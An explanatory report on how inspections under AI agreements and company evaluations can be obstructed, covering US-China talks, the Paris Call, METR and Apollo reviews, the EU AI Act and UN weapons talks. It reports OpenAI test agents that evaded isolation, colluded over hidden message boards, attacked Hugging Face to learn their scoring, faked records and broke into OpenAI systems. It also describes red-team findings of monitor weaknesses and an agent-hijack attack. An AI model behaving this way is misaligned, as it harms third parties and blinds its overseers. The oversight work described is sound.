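# How technical review and verification bodies in AI agreements can be obstructed or stalled

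## What a verification body does and where it can be stopped

A verification body checks whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. It may inspect sites, monitor equipment, test products or put the evidence before a panel of experts. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. Proposals to limit the development of artificial intelligence usually include a verification body because the parties cannot see each other's work. For example, several states might agree to cap the size of AI training runs, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that chips carry out. Each state would know its own total but would have to guess the others', because a data centre that is training a forbidden model looks much the same from outside as one that is answering customers'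 questions with a permitted model.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026), an essay with James McKeon on what nuclear history offers to AI, argues that uncertainty about a rival's capabilities pushes governments towards costly planning for the worst case, and that good verification lets them stop. The essay separates two kinds of checking that writers on AI often confuse. IAEA safeguards monitor a state's civilian nuclear programme and aim to detect, in good time, the diversion of enough nuclear material to matter for a weapon. In arms control, states check one another under a protocol they have negotiated. These checks can be very intrusive, as under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, or entirely remote, as with the sensor network that detects nuclear tests.

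Panda and McKeon also hold that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, with technology a lesser limit. If the same is true of AI, better instruments will solve only part of the problem. A party that fears a finding can obstruct the procedure without tampering with the instruments.

### One check in seven steps

In a hypothetical agreement, five states, A to E, cap training runs. The agreement has a small inspectorate and a council on which each state holds one seat. State A believes that E is training a model above the cap in an undeclared warehouse. A wants a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of any site, declared or not, where someone suspects a violation. As the inspected party, E has a chance to stop the inspection at every step.

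1. Suspicion. A needs grounds for asking: satellite pictures of new power lines, shipping records for chips, a tip from an employee. (A state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence go by the name of national technical means.) E can starve the suspicion by filing vague declarations and leaving questions about them unanswered.
2. Authorisation. Somebody has to order the inspection, either the head of the inspectorate or the council. Where the council decides, E or a friend of E withholds a vote that the order needs.
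3. Access. The inspectors must get through the door before the access deadline, the time by which E has to admit them. A visa that arrives a week late is enough to prevent it, and so is an objection to one of the inspectors once the team is at the airport.
4. Collection of evidence. The team counts chips, reads power meters and asks for computer logs, until E declares the logs a trade or military secret and closes the room.
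5. Finding. The inspectors write down what they conclude, and E disputes the draft line by line under a rule that bars publication while any dispute is open.
6. Decision. The council has to settle whether the finding amounts to a breach. E appeals to a tribunal, and the council must wait for a ruling even if the tribunal has too few judges to sit.
7. Consequence. A breach should cost something, such as sanctions or the loss of chip supplies, but a state with a veto can block the penalty.

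E can stop a check by blocking any one of the seven steps. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of going through (a made-up figure) and the steps were independent, the whole check would succeed about 48 per cent of the time (0.9⁷). For nine checks in ten to succeed, each step would have to work about 98.5 per cent of the time. In practice, the steps are not independent, and the odds depend heavily on the party the inspectors are dealing with. A cooperative party lets every step pass, while a determined one that loses the vote tries to obstruct the visas instead.

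E also does better if the check is stopped early. If the vote at the second step fails, there is only A's suspicion, whereas a veto at the seventh step comes after the inspectors have reported, and other governments can still act on the report.

### Who has to win the vote

The rules for authorisation and decision differ mainly in how many members it takes to stop something. Under a consensus rule, the council acts only if no member objects, so E alone can block the inspection even when A, B, C and D all want it. Under reverse consensus, which the World Trade Organization uses in trade disputes, the inspection goes ahead unless every member agrees to reject it. E would then have to persuade all the others, including A, which requested the inspection. Under majority rules, blocking the inspection takes more than one member but not all of them.

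| Rule in a council of five | The inspection goes ahead if | Fewest members who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | nobody objects | 1 |
| Four-fifths majority | at least four vote for it | 2 |
| Simple majority | at least three vote for it | 3 |
| Reverse consensus | at least one refuses to reject it | 5 |

The table does not account for time. Suppose the council has 48 hours to decide by simple majority, and E would lose by four votes to one. E asks for a legal opinion, the chair adjourns, and the 48 hours run out. The result then depends on the default outcome, which is what the rules prescribe if the deadline passes without a decision. If the default is no inspection, E has blocked the inspection without a vote. If the default is that the inspection goes ahead, the delay has worked against E, who now needs three votes to stop it. Drafters can combine either default with any voting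 rule, and their choice determines which side needs a decision before the deadline.

Reverse consensus and a default in favour of inspection let A send inspectors into E's data centre on a hunch, or just to see what is inside, so they may not suit every agreement.

### Objection and obstruction

Inspected parties have procedural rights because inspections can harm them. An inspector in an AI data centre may learn how the owner trains its models, how it arranges its chips, who its customers are and where its security is weak. A company can lose its contracts, or a state its supplies, before anybody corrects a false finding. Inspectors drawn from the party's rivals may also use the visit to spy. Spying is a realistic worry in this field. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Washington was already preoccupied in November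 2026 with allegations of Chinese espionage around the American chipmaker Nvidia, and China's foreign ministry called them groundless.

Obstruction means using a right, a dispute or delay to stop a verification body from reaching or publishing a finding, rather than to correct the finding. Motives are hard to prove, so it is more practical to judge an objection by its effect, which means asking whether the check would lead to a better finding or to none if the body upheld the objection in full.

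E may object to an inspector who used to work for a competing chipmaker, and if the inspectorate sends a substitute, the eventual finding is harder to attack. But an objection to everyone from any country with a chip industry may leave no competent team. Some secrecy claims are likewise compatible with inspection, while others block it. Under managed access, the inspected party may shield secrets as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. E might cover every screen that shows the model's design but let the team count the chips and read the electricity records. Suppose they find 10,000 H100-equivalents, each with the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, that have been running for 30 days. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and 30 days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the chips cannot have done more than roughly 2.6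 × 10²⁵ FLOP at that precision. If the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP, the inspectors can establish that the building is within it without seeing the model. If E had closed the whole site on grounds of secrecy, they could not have checked.

The test is awkward to apply in some cases. A finding is worth little once E has copied the model elsewhere and wiped the logs, so a "better finding" has to come in time to change something. Ten objections may each pass the test and each cause a week's delay, and one should then judge them together. The hardest case is a genuine secret that the inspectors cannot work around. Here it helps to ask whether E offers another way to get the same answer, since a party with a real secret and a clean record has good reason to look for one.

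### What exists between states in December 2026

The United States and China are the states whose consent matters most to any limit on AI, and they have begun talks on the subject. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He described this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The Chinese commerce ministry said the talks took place within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

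Days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments agreed to establish an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Another round of the dialogue was to follow in November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) carried the Chinese announcement. The US calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Stan also quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". By 17 November, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel, which incidents it covered or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks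 Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The channel covers only the first of the seven steps, and it depends on the party that had the incident to report it. A government that doesn't report an incident breaks no published rule. This is a minor criticism of a hotline, which is meant to keep one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it means the channel cannot replace an inspectorate.

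Bessent hoped for somewhat more from the next meeting. The Straits Times reported that in a speech on 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. In such an exchange, each government would describe its own tests but would not test the other's models. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

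Bessent added that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained that understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two sides then confirmed 27 November for the next round of the dialogue, again within the trade consultations, according to udn's Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

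The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is much longer. It came out of a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies as signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The declaration stayed open to new endorsements, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though Bessent took part in the discussion.

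The developers that signed agree to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to maintain mechanisms for shutting models down. They also agree to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. The text does not specify who decides what is appropriate, so in practice the developer decides. A developer could therefore refuse an evaluator at the access step and still claim to be keeping its commitment. The strongest passage commits the signatories to safety standards under the oversight of national authorities, with independent third-party evaluation. Any right of entry would have to come from national law. Internationally, the signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

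The Dutch text of the declaration and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list "verification" among urgent priorities, but the Canadian text omits the word. The difference matters less than it might because the declaration attaches no inspection procedure to the word. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks enforcement power, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* said it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

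No published text from the US-China dialogue, the Shenzhen talks or the Paris Call gives an inspectorate a right to enter a data centre, question its staff or test a model. These arrangements therefore offer no record of obstructed inspections, and the evidence has to come from four related sources. AI companies have begun to admit outside evaluators, and the signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The United Nations has expert bodies whose members and mandates governments can fight over. Draft texts, above all the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty, set out inspection powers that no state has yet accepted. The older weapons and trade regimes are the least like AI, but governments have tried most of these methods of obstruction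 there, against real inspectors and judges.

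## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers work on site and read some internal records. These researchers are the closest thing AI has to inspectors, but the companies they review invite them and help write the rules.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is party to the most important of these arrangements, but it has also worked under more restrictive terms. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) had remote access to the finished model, a version without guardrails, and the raw chain of thought, which is the text in which a model reasons before it answers. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its post. A company with that right can block a finding without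 giving a reason, simply by not responding to the draft. METR did publish its post, with a note about the approval at the top.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools. Agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an investigation by two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation as well as its findings, which makes this the best-documented outside review of an AI company so far.

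OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. Six resembled questions that METR had published the day before. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour.

The plan was for two days on site. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 agent transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts from a much simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

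The larger set let them check whether the evidence was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 per cent of it, since many had small gaps. A sample of 100 leaves a margin of roughly six percentage points around a figure near 90 per cent, which is precise enough to show that OpenAI had not held back, say, half of the transcripts. Any reviewer with two records of the same events can run this check with little effort.

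It does assume that the message board was intact. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, but by 19 July the agents had gained administrator rights over computers that ran it, so they could have deleted messages before the copy was made. The investigators thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. They also had no transcripts of the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which was out of scope because it continued after 13 July. This seemingly simple choice of dates excluded evidence on questions that OpenAI had agreed to have answered.

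The scope also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its planned repairs would help, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the attack was part of a pattern. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The investigators also could not query the internal model that was mainly responsible, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers too. This is a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it prevents outsiders from reproducing what the model did.

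The report came out on 26 August, ten days after the last visit. It found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test scored them. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had faked, all of them small experiments. OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen it beforehand.

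OpenAI could redact anything not already public, but it had agreed at the start that the investigators could describe their scope and terms. Their private report had quoted more than a hundred raw snippets of the models' reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text. Because readers can still follow the paraphrases, the redactions did much less damage than the limits on scope, which left safeguards unexamined.

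The investigators depended on OpenAI in two ways that are harder to see. The transcripts were so long that they had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They also relied on OpenAI for access to the model. OpenAI gave them free use of it, worth about $400,000, and raised their usage limit from 40 million tokens (fragments of text) a minute to 400 million. A less helpful company could have greatly slowed the review by leaving the limit unchanged.

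Outside evaluators also depend on companies' goodwill. METR took no payment, but Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Still, concern about future access can soften a report even when the company requests no changes.

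A second review at OpenAI that summer had stricter terms. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to attack the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. The summary appeared on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended. Some delay is reasonable in such a case, because a description of an unpatched weakness shows others how to exploit it. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the patches.

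### The White House Accord and the fight over publication

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both made promises about outside review. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access".

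On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to check it again, and assign a board committee to receive the reports. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

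The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together. A company could therefore pick an undemanding auditor, give it a narrow task and still comply. But this kind of audit had no settled standards when the companies signed, and detailed rules written in September 2026 might have locked in poor ones.

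Evaluators and companies were arguing over who would control the reports. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters investigation, says that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not fairly describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

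The companies fear for their trade secrets, since an evaluator who has spent months inside one laboratory could carry its methods to the next. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Evaluators can also lose secrets by accident. The nonprofit METR disclosed in an update of 31 August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

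METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, even in private conversation, and that only the researchers on an evaluation can see what the model writes. These precautions do not settle disputes in which the secret is itself evidence of risk. Suppose a company designs a model that can do much of its reasoning without writing it down. The design may be very valuable to a competitor, but it would also be among the first things an evaluator needs to know, because monitors that read the model's chain of thought would miss that reasoning.

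One way around this is to give the evaluator the unredacted report and let it publicly assess the redactions. Anthropic did this with METR when it published a report in early 2026 on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. In its review, METR (2026) assessed the redactions, including their general scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them. The method resembles managed access in weapons inspections. Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer have to take the company's word for what was redacted.

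Evaluators can also make pressure to change their conclusions visible. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risk from models that automate AI research. METR updated its review because it expected the report to change, and it published both versions with an appendix describing the differences. Readers can compare the two and judge whether the company's response corrected the review or weakened it.

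More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September listing the evaluators' minimum conditions: independent control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Protection from retaliation matters because the company decides whether an evaluator can come back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in return for their privileged access.

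### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic moved furthest, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question as long as it does not reveal the redacted text. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on AI alignment. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom bank regulators place in the largest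 banks. Unlike Anthropic, however, a bank does not choose its inspectors and cannot send them away.

These terms apply to the top of three levels. Evaluators at the bottom level carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is now at this level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. Anthropic says it needs the right of approval while new evaluators learn how its models operate and the two sides build a working relationship. That is reasonable for a first project, but it also means that every new evaluator knows from the start that its promotion depends on the company it is reviewing.

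OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four assessors and different terms for each.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has the widest remit. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. The team will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them during training, testing or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey.

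Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an inspector's.

Apollo's rules on conversations with OpenAI staff show that the same clause can be both a safeguard and an obstacle. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak with. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that allow Apollo to say when OpenAI has declined to attest and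 to explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The attestation rule keeps office rumours out of a published report, and Apollo can still seek support for the same finding in records. But it can only use records that OpenAI has agreed to supply, and an employee who reports something awkward must expect OpenAI to hear of the conversation. thezvi points out that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other staff may now be more cautious.

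Critics questioned whether the programme met Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the assessment teams. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In an early sign of this, OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with about eight weeks of broader access in early 2027.

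The most serious criticism is thezvi's observation that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's remit at Anthropic does include safety practices.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | Anthropic | OpenAI, which often approves team members too | Each company |
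| Who sets the scope | METR, across risks, incidents and practices | OpenAI and each assessor, by agreement | Each company and its auditor |
| Access | Close to that of internal risk staff | Selected models, records and staff | No minimum |
| Who may redact | Anthropic, in narrow categories | OpenAI, for confidential information | No rule |
| Who may delay publication | METR needs no prior approval | OpenAI may request a delay | No rule |
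| Who can end it | Either side, since it is voluntary | Pilots expire; renewal needs OpenAI's consent | Any signatory |
| If the company refuses | METR can publicise the limits | Apollo can publicise the limits | No legal penalty |

The bottom row is the weakest part of all three. A company that refuses a check faces some embarrassment, but only if the evaluator has kept the right to talk about it. That right matters more than it may seem, because governments and customers can act on a refusal once it is public, but it can't force the company to grant access.

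Reviews can also arrive late without anyone obstructing them. METR published its assessments of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. By then it had published its pre-release evaluation of another model, Claude Opus 5.5.

### Government testing in the United States

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar voluntary agreements with two government testers, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The American centre found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. It combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent's instructions, producing an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI's security measures had made the weaknesses look harmless at first, so the case is good evidence that outsiders with enough time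 find problems that a quick check would miss.

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that it amounts to licensing in practice. That month OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, and its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the government requested this. Such a request is hard for a company to refuse because the government has many other ways to hurt it.

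Outsiders cannot easily judge how the framework operates. The Information reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose details. Some secrecy is justified, since a list of the prompts that get a model to help with a weapon should stay private, but that reason does not extend to the testing procedure. Unless outsiders know which models the government tested, for how long, and what happened when a test went badly, they cannot distinguish a company that passed from one that waited for the 30 days to expire.

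### The legal duty in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes cooperation with outside evaluators a legal duty rather than a company's choice. It regulates general-purpose AI models and puts stricter obligations on those with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies, and the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

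The Act's scientific panel, whose experts must be independent of AI companies, can start a check. Under Article 90 it may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information by a set date. Under Article 92 the AI Office may evaluate the model itself, through a remote connection or with deeper access, including to source code. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and the Act gives the company no veto over the choice.

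Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that withholds information or access up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Article 93 also allows the Commission to restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. But the Act gives evaluators less freedom to publish than Anthropic's terms with METR do. Article 92 gives them no right to publish, and their findings go to the Commission, which must protect trade secrets.

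The 2024 text still leaves a company several ways to gain time. An alert permits the Commission to act but sets no deadline for its decision, so nothing happens if it hesitates. Before the AI Office demands information or access, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Act sets no time limit on that dialogue. If the purpose is to check compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model only when the information it has gathered is insufficient. This gives a company a reason to send many documents that almost answer the question. The condition does not apply to investigations of systemic risk, so officials who suspect stalling may be able to avoid it.

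If the dialogue, the demand for information and the request for access took a month each, the evaluators would begin work in the fourth month. METR, by contrast, went from an agreement with OpenAI to a published report in four weeks. Inspecting a reluctant company takes much longer than inspecting a willing one, even when the law supports the inspectors.

Article 94 accounts for little of the delay. It gives companies the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, under which the authorities must state their grounds and, unless the matter is urgent, give the company at least ten working days to reply before they take a measure. A two-week delay is reasonable if it can catch a mistake that could take a product off the market. A company can also sue in the EU's courts, and the case can last for years, but suing does not by itself stop the check, because the Commission's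 decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

The more serious gaps concern which models the duty covers. Models that were on the market before August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was internal, and a company in OpenAI's position could argue that the AI Office has no right to examine such a model until it reaches the market.

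## United Nations expert bodies on AI and autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, in Geneva since 2013. The EU's AI Office has a law to enforce, but these talks have yet to produce a binding rule that an inspector could check. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary devices. A group of governmental experts has led the talks since 2017, and its members speak for their governments rather than as independent experts.

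The group and the conference it reports to both work by consensus, which applies to procedure as well as to the final text. A meeting has to adopt an agenda and confirm its rules of procedure before anyone can discuss weapons, and a single delegation can block either step. A state that fears inspection can therefore avoid it by blocking the rule that inspectors would have enforced.

States also have a real disagreement about whether new rules are needed. In *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, Boulanin sorts the 2022 proposals into two camps. Russia, the United Kingdom and a group led by the United States started from the premise that international humanitarian law, the existing law on conduct in war, is enough. Chile, Mexico, Argentina and others wanted a new binding instrument. The head of the US delegation argued that "form should follow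 function", meaning that states should agree on the limits before deciding whether to make them law. Most states could accept a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, and the United States said its own proposal did not rule this out.

### Procedural disputes from 2021 to 2025

In 2021 the expert group failed to adopt a substantive report. Boulanin attributes much of the failure to Russia, India and Cuba, which opposed most of the draft. The Belgian chair published the text as a personal summary, which preserved the work but left the next conference without an agreed basis for negotiations. That conference, which ended on 17 December 2021, gave the group ten days in 2022 to consider "possible measures". Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for the weak mandate. The United States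 had proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, but the proposal found little support.

The group next met on 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia asked for a postponement, saying it was being discriminated against because Western sanctions kept some of its experts from flying directly from Moscow to Geneva. Switzerland replied that it had no travel restrictions on Russian officials. Britain said it had not held up the December conference when Covid rules kept its own delegates away. Both replies come from *We will not weaponise our way out of horror* (Acheson, 2022), a report for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons.

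The argument took up two of the five days, a fifth of the group's time for the year. The Brazilian chair then declared the meeting informal, so the rules of procedure no longer applied and nobody had to adopt an agenda. Delegations used the remaining three days to discuss proposals. But the organisers switched off the webcast, at Russia's insistence according to Acheson, so only people in Geneva could follow the discussion.

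The chair's use of informal meetings had let discussion continue in March, but it also gave Russia a way to keep the results out of the group's report in July. Russia argued that the report could not include the March discussions because they had been informal. When the United States suggested explaining why they had been informal, Russia objected to that too (Acheson, 2022, *Denial cannot stop the reality of momentum*). Russia also opposed a proposal to double the group's meeting time to 20 days in 2023.

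Russia spent much of the July session disputing the presence of campaign groups, sometimes with support from Cuba and India. On the last evening, after the interpreters had gone home, it tried again to have the campaigners removed, and the chair refused. By then, the draft had lost its details on human control and possible measures, according to Acheson's *Road to nowhere* (2022). Boulanin found that the only surviving recommendation was for states to "intensify" their consideration of the proposals.

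The annual conferences had similar problems. In November 2023 Russia objected to observers, and for the first time the parties held the entire meeting informally and negotiated its outcome behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. The resulting mandate, reproduced in United Nations (2025), gave the expert group 10 days a year, the figure Russia had wanted, and again required it to adopt its report by consensus. In November 2024 Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia's objections to civil society* (2024) reports that the parties again met informally.

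By 2025, the expectation of a dispute was enough to shorten the meeting. According to *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (Varella, 2025), the meeting's Ugandan president had accepted the job on the understanding that three days would be cut to one, and the session lasted 31 minutes. The Eastern European states gave up their turn to nominate a president for the 2026 conference. The Non-Aligned Movement then failed to find a candidate, and a Swiss ambassador finally took the post in June 2026.

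### Russia's case against the observers

Russia explained its reasons at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. Its delegate complained that observers had made politicised accusations against states at earlier meetings, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia interprets the rules of procedure as giving non-governmental and regional bodies no automatic right to speak in plenary. It said a compromise had been available and that the European Union in particular had received it badly. It then accepted the rules for that one meeting, on condition that observers kept to their areas of expertise and did not accuse anyone.

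Russia's objection to observers is hard to see as an ordinary procedural dispute, because Russia also tried to keep three days of discussion out of a report and opposed extra meeting time. Neither move had anything to do with the conduct of observers. Taken alone, the objection would look ordinary, since a treaty's members are entitled to decide who may address them and Russia had reason to expect criticism of its war. If the other members had upheld it in full, they would have lost useful expertise but could still have negotiated.

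Consensus serves a legitimate purpose by assuring states with large armies that countries without autonomous weapons cannot outvote them on how they may defend themselves. Without that assurance, these states might never have joined the talks. Consensus also makes it harder for states to disown a text they have adopted. But it gives the most leverage to the state most willing to let the meeting fail.

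### The decision of November 2026

The expert group finished its work on 4 September 2026, at the end of a three-year mandate, when it adopted by consensus a set of elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature", in the words of a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, or about 55 per cent of its members.

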